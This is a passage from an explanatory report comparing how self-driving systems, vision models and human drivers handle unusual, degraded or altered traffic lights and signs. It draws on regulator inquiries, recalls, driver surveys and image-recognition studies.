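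Neel Bhatt, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told FOX 4 that self-driving systems will not work well in situations missing from their training data. That may be what happened here, but a simpler possibility is that almost no light from the lamp reached the camera. In that case, more training pictures of dim lamps would not have helped much. This was probably a degraded image of an ordinary traffic light. A person in the same lane might have struggled to see the light too, but we can't tell from the video taken from another driver's car, because it shows the light from a different angle.

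### Teslas at red lights

The largest official collection of red-light cases concerns Tesla. In October 2025 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, opened an inquiry into traffic violations by Teslas with Full Self-Driving switched on. The inquiry covers about 2.9 million cars. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the document that opened it, counts 58 reports of violations of all kinds, including driving on the wrong side of the road. It lists 18 complaints, one media report and six crashes involving red lights, and four of the crashes injured people.

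These reports mix failures to recognize a light with failures to obey one. Some drivers complained that the car displayed the wrong signal state on its screen, others that it didn't stop fully or that it stopped and then set off before the light changed. At least some of the six crashes happened after the car had come to a complete stop.

When a self-driving car stops at a red light and then sets off while the light is still red, an outside observer cannot tell what went wrong. The software probably identified the light correctly at first, since the car stopped. It may then have failed to act on the red light, or it may have switched to the wrong light while the car waited, such as a green one meant for the next lane.

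The car's own records could show how its software classified the signal. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter of 3 December, the regulator NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It also asked how the software had classified the signal in each crash, whether that classification was correct, and whether it conflicted with the map.

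The opening document suggests that location can matter. Several of the incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, and NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to fix the problem there. Random errors would be unlikely to cluster at one junction. Something about the junction presumably caused the software's errors, perhaps the position of the lights or a mistake in the map, but NHTSA did not identify it.

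NHTSA otherwise describes the signals only as red lights and mentions nothing unusual about their design, so the inquiry is weak evidence about unfamiliar lights. It is useful mainly as a warning against blaming a light's design too quickly. If cars sometimes run standard red lights, a car that runs an unusual one did not necessarily do so because of its design.

The latest official count, also in the December letter, is 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, again for all types of violation. The inquiry was still running in March 2026, according to Electrek, and UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools* mentioned it in October 2026 without reporting an outcome. This inquiry is easy to confuse with another one into Teslas driving in poor visibility, which NHTSA moved to a more advanced stage in March 2026.

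### Lights on lorries and school buses

In 2021, a Tesla was driving behind a lorry carrying traffic lights, and its screen showed traffic lights on the road ahead. *Tesla vs. Stoplights* (2021), a short post on a personal blog, has pictures of the screen and the lorry.

The car detected real lights but failed to recognize that they controlled no lane. A map check would probably have caught the error. The post does not mention braking, so the car may have displayed the lights without acting on them.

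School buses present the opposite problem, because other drivers must obey their lights. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop arm. On an undivided road in Texas, traffic in both directions must then stop. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past buses that were displaying these signals. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the Austin school district documented 19 cases, including one in which a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car.

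In the recall notice it filed in December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explained that its cars were slowing or stopping for the school buses but then setting off too early. Waymo had programmed them to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles, and a software release in August had changed how they predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. By Waymo's account, the cars failed to obey a signal they had already responded to. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November.

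A case on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal accident investigator, reconstructed it from video in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up students. Three other vehicles then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed before the worker answered "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and one more vehicle followed without a crash.

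In this case the car stopped correctly and sent the right question, but a person misread the signal. People were probably driving the other five vehicles that illegally passed the school bus, since the NTSB identifies only one of the six as having an automated driving system. However, it calls the five only "passenger vehicles" and does not describe who was driving. Any human drivers who passed the flashing bus may have understood the signal and ignored it.

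The violations continued after the recall. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reported another in Austin on 25 March 2026. In November NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 cars to find out whether the fix had worked, because most of the known incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The fix might have fallen short partly because, as the January case suggests, software that no longer hurries out of a bus's way can still act on a wrong answer from a remote worker.

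Later that month Waymo issued another recall, partly because its cars had trouble at junctions where police officers or city workers directed traffic. Their hand signals override the traffic light, so a car can read a red light correctly and still be wrong to wait. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, judged the cars very good in normal conditions but weak when something unexpected happens. San Francisco's city government holds a similar view, according to GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by the magazine *Fast Company*.

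### Incidents and crash rates

We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases. People film a car that runs a red light but not the thousands that stop, so collections of incidents leave out nearly all the successes. NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles its customers had driven with the software on, which would help, but mileage is a poor substitute for the number of unusual lights the cars met. The San Francisco data comes closest to a proper count, but Waymo's total there includes stops with many other causes.

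We can also learn little about neural networks alone from these incidents. In San Francisco the problem was the supply of human help, in the autumn school-bus cases it was the software that plans the car's movements, and in January it was a remote worker. Only the Dallas light and the lorry point fairly directly to the software that interprets camera images, and the evidence for those two cases is a company's brief statement and a blog post.

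Waymo's overall safety record is much better documented. *Fortune* reported in November 2026 that, in Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gave a similar figure of 80% in late 2025, when the company also claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo compares its cars' crashes per mile with a rate for people driving in the same cities, which has to be estimated because people don't report every crash. NPR notes that the website Ars Technica and the newsletter *Understanding AI* independently examined the safety claim and supported it.

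The figure does not apply to Tesla. Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, called the data analysis behind Tesla's safety claims weak and misleading.

Self-driving software can have a low crash rate and still perform poorly at unusual lights, because those lights are rare. As an invented example, suppose that one mile in a thousand includes an unusual light. On ordinary miles, people have 5 injury crashes per million miles and the software has 0.9. On miles with an unusual light, people have 10 and the software has 50. Over all miles, people average about 5.0 and the software about 0.95, so the software still has 81% fewer injury crashes.

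The injury-crash rate also misses most of the harm described here. Delaying an ambulance does not count as a crash, and neither does passing a school bus without hitting anyone. The Dallas car would not have affected the rate either, because the other drivers got out of its way.

Waymo counted its own cars' crossings at dark traffic lights in San Francisco, but its figures do not include how many human drivers came to the same lights that day or how many of them stopped. The figures are therefore not enough to judge whether the cars did worse than people.

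## How well do people read traffic lights and signs they have not seen before?

Human drivers also meet unfamiliar signals, most often when a road authority introduces a new one. In the United States, traffic engineers have tested drivers on two such signals, a flashing yellow arrow for left turns and a beacon that stops cars at pedestrian crossings. The tests mostly showed the signal in plain view, so drivers could easily find it and tell which lamp was lit, but many misunderstood what it required them to do.

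### Cues that repeat one another

The red and green lamps of an ordinary traffic light differ in both colour and position. People with red-green colour blindness, which affects roughly one in twelve men of European descent, can go by position when the colours look alike. Some Canadian provinces, including Quebec, also use different shapes, with square red lamps, diamond-shaped amber ones and round green ones.

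Having both colour and position as cues only helps while they agree. On Tipperary Hill in Syracuse, New York, a traffic light has had green on top for decades. A colour-blind visitor who relied on position there would mistake green for red and red for green. The fact that the light has lasted is poor evidence of how well people read it the first time, since those who pass it every day know about it. An experiment with two new signals that differed mainly in colour is better evidence of which cue drivers trust.

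### The flashing yellow arrow

At many American junctions, a plain green circle lets a driver turn left, but only after giving way to oncoming cars. Some drivers think it means they can go first. Engineers proposed the flashing yellow arrow as a clearer signal for the same rule, and federal authorities approved it in 2006.

In *Potential Application of the Flashing Yellow Arrow Permissive Indication*, Knodler, Noyce and colleagues (2006) tested the flashing yellow arrow on 264 drivers in Massachusetts and Wisconsin who had no experience of it. About 50 of them drove a simulator, a full-size car facing a wide screen, past 14 junctions. Two junctions had the flashing yellow arrow, and two had a flashing red arrow, which requires drivers to stop before looking for a gap. Oncoming cars were waiting at all four, so a driver who went without waiting for a gap caused a crash or a near miss.

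Drivers made that mistake ten times at the yellow arrows, nine of them at the first yellow arrow they met. If every driver met two yellow arrows, the error rate was about 18% at the first and 2% at the second. (Knodler and colleagues give about 10% for the first exposure, but that seems to be the average of the two.) Nobody made the mistake at the red arrows, but on 16 occasions drivers kept waiting after the oncoming cars had gone, until a researcher told them to move.

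Both signals were flashing arrows, so the difference probably comes from the colour. Drivers who didn't know the new rule seem to have relied on what the colour usually means. With red, this made them wait needlessly, which is annoying but rarely dangerous.

The other 210 drivers saw the signals only in pictures on a computer, with the lamps flashing. Asked what they would do if they wanted to turn left, 61% or 62% chose "yield" at the yellow arrow, depending on the layout of the lamps. Counting the overcautious answer "stop, then wait for a gap" as correct raises this to 76%. By the same count, over 90% of the drivers who had just finished the simulator drive answered correctly. They may have learned from a single drive in which a wrong guess could put them in conflict with oncoming cars. But 72% of them had a college degree, against about 40% of the others, so the groups were not well matched.

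Missouri's transport department got similar results from people near the state's only three junctions with a flashing yellow arrow. Henery (2008), in *Assessment of Driver Recognition of Flashing Yellow Left-Turn Arrows in Missouri*, reports that staff gave a short laptop test to 204 people, who were either passers-by or members of one driving class. For each animated picture, they chose between "go", "yield" and "stop". On average, 72% answered correctly for the flashing yellow arrow, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

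The answers depended on the colour of the neighbouring lights. When the lights for traffic going straight on were green, 80% of people answered correctly and 10% chose "go". When those lights were red, only 65% answered correctly and 19% chose "go". A driver who sees red for the cars alongside may reasonably assume that the oncoming cars have red too. But the oncoming cars have green, so a driver who acted on that assumption would move into their path.

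Nearly half of Henery's respondents said they had never seen the arrow on the road. Of these, 56% read it correctly when the neighbouring lights were red and 74% when they were green. Those who had seen it did better, at 75% and 84%.

Henery also found that 94% understood the older green circle, and recommended caution about installing more arrows. The comparison is rather unfair to the arrow, because a sign beside the green circle told drivers to yield on green. Drivers also understand the arrow better with a similar sign. *Driver Comprehension and Operations Evaluation of Flashing Yellow Arrows* reports an online survey of 363 drivers in which added signs significantly raised the share of correct answers and reduced the dangerous "go" answers. People can learn a new rule from one line of text, which a conventional traffic-light detector can't use.

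Learning the new signal also affected how drivers read an old one. *An Evaluation of Driver Comprehension of Solid Yellow Indications* tested 212 drivers' understanding of the steady yellow arrow, which warns that red is coming, before and after showing them the flashing one. Only 34% gave the same answer both times. The changes were toward caution, so they were probably harmless.

Drivers do seem to learn the flashing yellow arrow eventually. Many years after its approval, the Minnesota Department of Transportation surveyed drivers online with six pairs of signal pictures. The survey's main result is the title of the department's summary, *Drivers correctly interpret flashing yellow arrows for left turns* (2024).

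### The pedestrian beacon

The pedestrian hybrid beacon hangs over a crossing and has two red lamps above a yellow one. It stays dark until a pedestrian presses a button, then runs through a sequence that ends with the two red lamps flashing in turn. During the flashing, drivers may go once the crossing is clear.

Jalayer, Hosseini and Brown (2020), in *Evaluating the Pedestrian Hybrid Beacon's Effectiveness*, studied the beacon in New Jersey, where it was still rare. They emailed a survey to 79,567 addresses in ten cities and received only 321 complete replies (0.4%), so the respondents may differ a lot from ordinary drivers. About 86% of respondents had never heard of the beacon. Respondents saw pictures of each stage, including the pedestrian signal, and marked the stages in which drivers may go. The researchers also filmed drivers at three beacons. Two of the crossings had very few pedestrians,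 so the table uses the third, in Morristown.

| What the beacon shows | What drivers should do | Survey: "drivers may go" | Morristown: drivers who drove on (midday / late afternoon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Go | 74% | 92% / 90% |
| Flashing yellow | Slow down | 65% | 28% / 81% |
| Steady yellow | Prepare to stop | 48% | 47% / 67% |
| Steady red | Stop | 5% | 41% / 45% |
| Flashing red | Go once the crossing is clear | 7% | 43% / 39% |

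Nearly all the respondents knew that drivers must stop at a steady red, so ignorance of the rule is unlikely to explain why more than 40% of Morristown's drivers went through it. Most of the town's pedestrians crossed without waiting for their signal, so the crossing may often have been empty by the time the light turned red.

A later University of Massachusetts study suggests another way this happens. According to Axios' *Drivers can't figure out new pedestrian crosswalks* (2025), some drivers stop too early, while the beacon is still yellow. Drivers who arrive a moment later see a red light and nobody crossing, and assume they can go. On four-lane roads, 29% of drivers ran the steady red and 69% ran the flashing red. Drivers did best on two-lane roads in Somerville and Cambridge, where the beacons are more common. This may be because drivers there are more familiar with the beacons, or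 because the roads are narrower.

The flashing red produced the opposite pattern in New Jersey. Only 7% of respondents said that drivers may go, but in Morristown, 54% of drivers with a clear crossing ahead went at midday and 60% in the late afternoon. The survey question was harsh because the right answer depends on whether anyone is crossing, and "no" is the safe reply. A driver can see that the crossing is empty or follow the car in front. So some drivers probably did the right thing without knowing the rule, while others knew the rule for steady red and broke it.

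People who misunderstand the flashing red may be applying a rule from another signal. MnDOT's *User understanding of pedestrian hybrid beacon operation* (2025) calls this stage poorly understood and notes that it resembles the signal at a railway crossing. Drivers who wait as they would for a train hold up traffic unnecessarily.

The beacon can still protect pedestrians when drivers do not know what its last stage means, as long as they stop at red. Jalayer and colleagues cite an early field study of five beacons in Tucson, Arizona, where a city official had invented the design, in which at least 97% of drivers complied. They also cite a before-and-after study there that found 69% fewer crashes involving pedestrians. They attribute Michigan's lower compliance to drivers being less used to the beacon.

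### Dark signals

A dark beacon looks much like a dark traffic light, but drivers should carry on past the beacon, whereas at an ordinary junction with failed lights they should stop and take turns. About a quarter of the New Jersey respondents didn't mark the beacon's dark stage as one in which drivers may go. But in practice, fewer than one driver in 500 stopped at a dark beacon at the two quieter crossings. Some of those who drove on may not have noticed the beacon, which is harmless, but failing to notice a dark traffic light at a junction could be fatal.

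Reports of drivers going straight through failed traffic lights are easy to find. In the Minnesota Star Tribune's *Traffic lights out?*, a St. Paul resident was surprised by how many drivers did this after a storm cut the power. KSST Radio's *When Traffic Signal Lights Are Not Working* reports a complaint from the Texas transport department about drivers "barreling on through" a junction of two highways without slowing down. Both outlets remind people of the rule for failed lights, which the St. Paul resident suspected many don't know.

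Such anecdotes leave out the successes, as videos of self-driving cars do. They also don't separate drivers who missed the unlit lamps from those who forgot or ignored the rule. Measurements are scarce. *Beacon* (2024), which is unrelated to the pedestrian beacon, describes itself as the first real-world dataset of traffic at junctions during blackouts.

Road authorities don't seem to trust drivers to spot an unlit signal unaided. When the power fails, traffic lights run by Caltrans, California's transport department, switch to batteries and flash red for several hours before they go dark. Flashing red is more familiar to drivers than an unlit signal. Caltrans also puts reflective yellow borders around signals so that drivers can see the housing when no lamp is lit. Neither measure teaches drivers the rule for unlit signals.

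### Reversed and redesigned road signs

Researchers have shown people and a neural network the same altered pictures of road signs. In *On the Limitation of Convolutional Neural Networks in Recognizing Negative Images*, Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2017) made negatives of pictures of 43 kinds of German road sign. Each colour value X, on a scale from 0 to 1, becomes 1 − X, so black turns white and red turns cyan, but the outlines stay in place.

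Ten people sorted ordinary pictures and negatives into the 43 classes, with an example of each class to refer to. Nobody had told them to expect negatives. The network had learned only from ordinary pictures.

| Pictures | People, ordinary | People, reversed | Network, ordinary | Network, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 98.5% | 97.3% | 98.5% | 12.7% |
| Greyscale | 98.0% | 96.4% | 98.1% | 12.3% |

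People and the network started from the same accuracy, which makes their losses easy to compare. People's accuracy then fell by between one and two percentage points, while the network's fell by about 86. The network still did better than random guessing, which would score about 4%.

Hosseini and colleagues think people notice the colours are useless and look for whatever else sets a sign apart. Only one German sign is an octagon, for instance, so an octagon in any colour must be the stop sign. This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly, and ten people are too few to say much about how individuals differ. People may also have had some practice, since many have seen photographic negatives, and white symbols on black are fairly common.

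How much accuracy a network lost on negatives depended on its training pictures. A slightly deeper network of the same type, trained on photographs of animals and vehicles, fell from 84% to 48%. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that it lost less accuracy because birds and cars come in many colours, whereas all the signs of one kind look nearly the same. These networks were small by later standards, so the figures are a poor guide to how a 2026 system would score.

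In *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, Shua, David and Sharif (2024) redesigned traffic signs so that someone who adds a faint pattern or a few stickers is less likely to mislead a network. A computer search chose new symbols and symbol colours for seven kinds of sign but left the outer shape alone. Under attack, a network's accuracy rose from 49% to 74% with the set of signs designed to resist faint patterns, and from 68% to 84% with the set designed to resist stickers. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures also rose slightly.

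To check that people could still read the redesigned signs, Shua and colleagues had 118 volunteers each classify 14 pictures, choosing from seven answers. They excluded ten volunteers with abnormally low scores. Of the remaining 108, those who saw the standard signs averaged 94%. Those who saw the redesigned signs averaged 90% on the set designed to resist faint patterns and 93% on the set designed to resist stickers. Only the drop to 90% was statistically significant.

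The volunteers had first looked at a legend with every sign and its meaning, so the test measured whether they could recognise a sign they had just read about rather than work out a new one unaided. The networks had an even bigger advantage, since they had trained on thousands of pictures of the new signs.

Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, trained networks on one country's signs and tested them on the other's and on a proposed new Austrian design. Across 24 kinds of sign, the networks scored about 99% on designs they had trained on and between 75% and 84% on designs they had not. A few kinds of sign caused much of the drop. For example, networks trained on German signs read 82% of the current Austrian signs correctly, but only 1% of those for lorries with trailers, which they often mistook for plain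 lorries.

Maletzky and colleagues expect that an Austrian would understand a German sign at once, which is plausible, but they did not test any people. Shua and colleagues used the same method to make their pictures, starting from photographs of Austrian motorways. They did test people, but they showed them a legend first and compared them with retrained networks. So neither study compared people and networks on a design that was new to both.

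### From road signs to traffic lights

None of the experiments described so far gave people and a network the same redesigned traffic lights. Hosseini and colleagues' test comes closest in method, but it would probably have a different result with traffic lights. A road sign keeps its outline and symbol when its colours are inverted. On a traffic light, a lit red lamp would turn cyan, a lit green one magenta, and the unlit lamps almost white. With round lamps, position would be the only familiar cue left, and people's accuracy might well fall by more than a point or two.

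The result is also hard to apply to traffic lights because the road-sign experiments reward only the ability to read a sign without relying on colour. A network that ignored colour altogether would do very well on reversed road signs, but at a traffic light it would have to guess from position. Reading traffic lights well requires relying on colour when the light is inverted and on something else when the colours are faded.

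The driver surveys and the tests of detectors are even harder to combine, because they measure different abilities. Henery's survey tested whether drivers knew a rule, and 72% did. In a self-driving car, an engineer can write that rule into the planning software, as long as the network has a label for the signal. Lu and colleagues' tests measured how well detectors recognized rotated lights, so their scores aren't comparable with the drivers' 72%.

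Survey respondents also have time to study the picture, whereas drivers in the simulator saw the new arrow come on about 30 metres before the stop line. The surveys are therefore useful evidence of what people know, but the simulator is better evidence of what they would do at speed.

Indirect evidence suggests that people with normal colour vision would read an inverted light correctly in daylight, since drivers in the simulator seem to have relied on colour even when the rest of the signal was new to them. This evidence does not provide an error rate for inverted lights, and it gives no reason to expect that people would guess what a fourth, white lamp means.

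## How do people and networks compare on other altered images?

In studies not about traffic, researchers have often asked people and networks to name the objects in the same altered pictures. Most of these experiments used degraded images. In 2018 people did much better than networks on many of them, but by 2025 the best networks had matched or passed people. Fewer experiments have used altered objects, and people have kept their lead longer on those.

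### Noise and blur in 2018

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three well-known networks of the time on twelve kinds of distortion. The pictures were ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle and truck, altered with noise, blur, lower contrast and so on, usually at several strengths. People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, as in the *modelvshuman* tests described earlier. The short display limited them, as far as possible, to processing each picture in a single pass, as the networks did.

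The networks had learned 1,000 much finer categories. To compare their answers with people's, Geirhos and colleagues added up the probabilities a network gave to the finer categories within each broad one, such as all its breeds of dog, and took the broad category with the highest total as its answer. They collected 82,880 answers from people, though only five or six people took part in most experiments.

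People and networks did about equally well on greyscale and false-colour pictures. People did slightly better on low-contrast pictures and much better on pictures that were noisy, blurred, or turned sideways or upside down. With a moderate amount of random noise, people named 45.6% of the objects correctly, while a network trained only on ordinary pictures named 6.2%, about what guessing would give.

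The networks' errors also followed a different pattern from people's. As the pictures got worse, people's answers stayed spread over all 16 categories, while each network increasingly gave the same few answers. ResNet-152, for example, labelled almost every very noisy picture a bottle. A program that reads traffic lights could cause fatal crashes if it defaulted to green in this way, while defaulting to red would mostly cause needless stops.

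Geirhos and colleagues then tried to fix this by training networks on distorted pictures. Networks trained from scratch on one distortion beat people at that distortion by a wide margin, but they seldom improved at the others and sometimes got worse. For example, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, stayed close to chance on uniform noise, which shifts each pixel by a random amount. The two kinds of noise look much the same to a person. Even a network trained on eight kinds of picture scored only 11% to 14% on a noise left out of its training, compared with over 70% for a network trained on that noise.

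The detectors that Lu and colleagues retrained on rotated traffic lights may well have the same limitation.

### Larger training sets

Three years later, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a larger scale in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, the study behind the *modelvshuman* benchmark. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on 17 sets of altered pictures and tested 52 networks. Some of these had trained on about a billion pictures, compared with about a million for the networks of 2018. The best networks were now more accurate than people on most of the sets. People still had only a glimpse of each picture, so the result applies only to quick recognition.

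The networks may have improved because they learned to recognise objects in a more general way, or because the larger training sets contained so many blurred and noisy pictures that nothing in the test was new to them.

*LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) lends some support to the second explanation. The researchers searched LAION, a vast collection of captioned web pictures on which many recent models have trained. They easily found the same sorts of noise, blur, weather and compression faults as in ImageNet-C, for years the standard test of recognition on distorted pictures. A model trained on LAION could therefore do well on ImageNet-C simply because its training pictures included the same kinds of distortion.

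### Six distortions that are rare on the web

To find out which explanation was right, Li and colleagues invented six distortions so artificial that even a web-sized collection should contain few examples. By a common statistical measure of the distance between two sets of pictures, their new test is about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

Nineteen students sorted the distorted pictures into 16 categories, such as ball, snake and fruit, giving 11,400 answers in all. They had 2.5 seconds to look at each picture and earned a bonus for doing well. The researchers tested 58 vision models on more than 130,000 pictures and tried the vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on a smaller sample.

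The third column of the table compares the best model with the best person. The last two columns give the accuracy of one large network before and after extra training on the six distortions.

| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Best model against best person | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Other pictures of similar colour replace small tiles | About level | 45.2% | 80.6% |
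| Vertical lines | Only bent vertical strokes remain | About level, but people ahead at the greatest strength | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | Horizontal strips and colours slip sideways | About level | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Neighbouring squares of a grid differ sharply in brightness | Model far ahead | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | Squares, circles and stars clutter the view | Model far ahead | 64.4% | 89.8% |
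| Stickers | Patches of other images cover parts of the object | Model far ahead | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the best models have become better at handling unexpected pictures in general, not only the distortions they trained on. The evidence is fairly strong. People had more than twelve times as long to look as in the earlier experiments, so their scores are less likely to be due to a lack of time. The researchers also left out simpler distortions that current models already handled well, which put the models at a disadvantage.

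But the comparison also favours the models in some ways. For each distortion and strength, it sets the best of 58 models against the best of 19 people, so the best model may differ each time. A car has to use whichever model it has. The large network in the table got only a quarter of the sticker pictures right before its extra training, although the best model easily beat the best person on them. The photographs also came from ImageNet, which many of the models had trained on. Li and colleagues suspect that the models partly used the background, as someone might recognise a boat by the water around it.

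The extra training tested whether the distorted pictures still held enough information for recognition. It raised the network's average over the six distortions from 57% to 88%. So even a broadly trained network left much of the available information unused until it was trained on these particular distortions, much as in 2018.

The best networks can no longer be expected to fail on degraded images that people can cope with. This is relevant to a traffic light in fog, or to one as dim as the light in Dallas seems to have been. But the software in a given car may not be as good as the best of the 58 models.

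### Ordinary objects in odd places and poses

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet*, a well-known test of altered objects. They paid people to photograph household objects at home and told them how to turn each object, which room to put it in and where to hold the camera. In the resulting 50,000 photographs, an oven glove might lie on a bathroom floor or a chair on its back. Networks of the time scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet.

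*ObjectNet Dataset: Reanalysis and Correction* (Borji, 2020) points out that the photographs often show several objects, with no indication of which one the network should label. This caused some of that loss, largely independently of odd poses. Cropping the photographs to the right object first recovered roughly 10 to 15 points, but a large drop remained.

More varied training data helped here too. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned pictures from the web. CLIP and an older network both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on ObjectNet CLIP scored 72.3% and the older network 32.6%. A year later CoCa, a larger model from Google, reached 82.7% on ObjectNet.

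These averages do not include people. In *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023) showed people pictures from ImageNet and ObjectNet for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds. The team rated a picture as hard if people needed a long look to recognise the object. The models' accuracy fell steeply on hard pictures, while people's stayed fairly stable. Most pictures in both collections were easy, so a model can have a high average accuracy while doing badly on the hard ones.

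Viewing time also mattered in a test of unusual poses. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) found that people were excellent at the task with unlimited viewing time, while most of the networks did badly, as did vision-language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5. When the researchers cut the viewing time, people's accuracy fell to the networks' level. People evidently do something useful in the extra time, but the experiment doesn't show what. They may mentally rotate the object.

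A driver usually has that time. At 50 km/h, a car takes about seven seconds to cover the last 100 metres to a traffic light, so even a driver who mostly watches the road can look at the light more than once. This evidence suggests that an inverted light would trouble people most if they saw it late, for instance after rounding a bend.

Gemini 1.5 was an exception. It handled the unusual poses very well, so even in 2024 not all networks had this weakness. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell how it did this, because Google does not publish the model's design or training data in detail.

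### Familiar things with one part changed

An inverted traffic light differs from an ordinary one only in the order of its lamps. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested changes of roughly this size. They edited pictures of well-known things, for example giving a dog a fifth leg or the three-striped Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked leading vision-language models to count the legs or stripes. The models counted correctly in the ordinary pictures but averaged 17% accuracy on the altered ones, where most of their wrong answers were the number that was correct for the ordinary version.

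The fifth-leg result is more worrying for traffic lights than any of the results on noise and blur, because nothing hid the leg and the models still answered as if it were not there. A model that did the same at a junction would report the usual light instead of the one showing.

It is less clear by how much people would have outperformed the models. Anyone who counts the legs of a five-legged dog will presumably get to five, but someone who sees the picture for a fifth of a second, as in Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, might well miss the extra leg too. The task also requires more than recognition, because a model can recognize the dog and still miscount its legs. The comparable error with traffic lights would be to find the light but name the wrong lamp.

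The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025. Newer models are much stronger in general, but a test from late 2026 shows that counting objects in a picture is still a weak point.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) gives the scores of 18 recent models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one question, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 questions with pictures and 228 with text alone.

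The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. Under the strict rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on each of four tries. On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Under the strict rule, they passed 85.8% of the families on average, and the weakest of the 18 models passed 18.6%. The five best could solve every family at least some of the time, so their failures reflect inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

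The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single tries. Passing a family requires 16 correct answers in a row, so if its errors were random, it would pass about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). It passed 92.4%. Its errors must therefore be concentrated in a few families that it repeatedly gets wrong. A car with errors of this kind could read nearly every light correctly but keep misreading the same unusual one.

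*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four people attempted each original question and at least three of them got it right. They averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored higher on a single attempt, although their figure also covers the variants.

The human figure can't be compared with the 85.8%, because people weren't tested on variants or given repeated tries. If people's errors were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. The true rate is almost certainly higher, since people's errors probably cluster too. People would also remember an answer they had already worked out, while a model starts afresh on each try. A fair test would need many people and a way to keep them from recognising the questions.

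The choice of questions also worked against the models. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong in four tries. Funke and colleagues' experiment with cropped photographs showed that it can matter a great deal whether test items are chosen by people's failures or by models' failures. The exam is good evidence that strong models still have gaps where people do not expect them, but it does little to show that people are more reliable overall.

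The gaps are mostly in vision. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped with them far less than with text. According to Rojas, misjudged positions, directions and paths accounted for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. The mugs and the neon sign are ordinary objects in clear view, not altered ones, but a model needs the same skills to notice that a traffic light's lit lamp is at the bottom of the housing, or that it has four lamps instead of three.

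### Equal accuracy and different mistakes

Accuracy measures how many pictures an observer gets wrong but not which ones, so Li and colleagues also measured error consistency, the overlap in errors beyond chance. Between people and models on LAION-C, it ranged from 0 to 0.4. If a person and a network each misread 20 pictures out of 100, they would share about ten errors at 0.4 and only the four expected by chance at 0. Li and colleagues note that the range was the same in 2021, for older models and different pictures, so the models' errors had not become more like people's even though the models had become much more accurate.

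Differences between people's errors and networks' errors can be useful. If a car and its remote human helper each misread 5% of odd lights, and their errors are unrelated, both will misread only 0.25% of them. If they always misread the same lights, both will misread 5%, and the helper won't catch any of the car's errors. But these differences also mean that engineers can't find a network's weak spots by looking for lights that would confuse a person.

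Some types of model share more of people's errors than others. Xu and colleagues compared three types on the *modelvshuman* pictures. Convolutional networks, the oldest type, slide small filters across the picture and build up an interpretation from local detail. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and relate every patch to every other. Early vision-language models, such as CLIP, learn to match pictures with captions.

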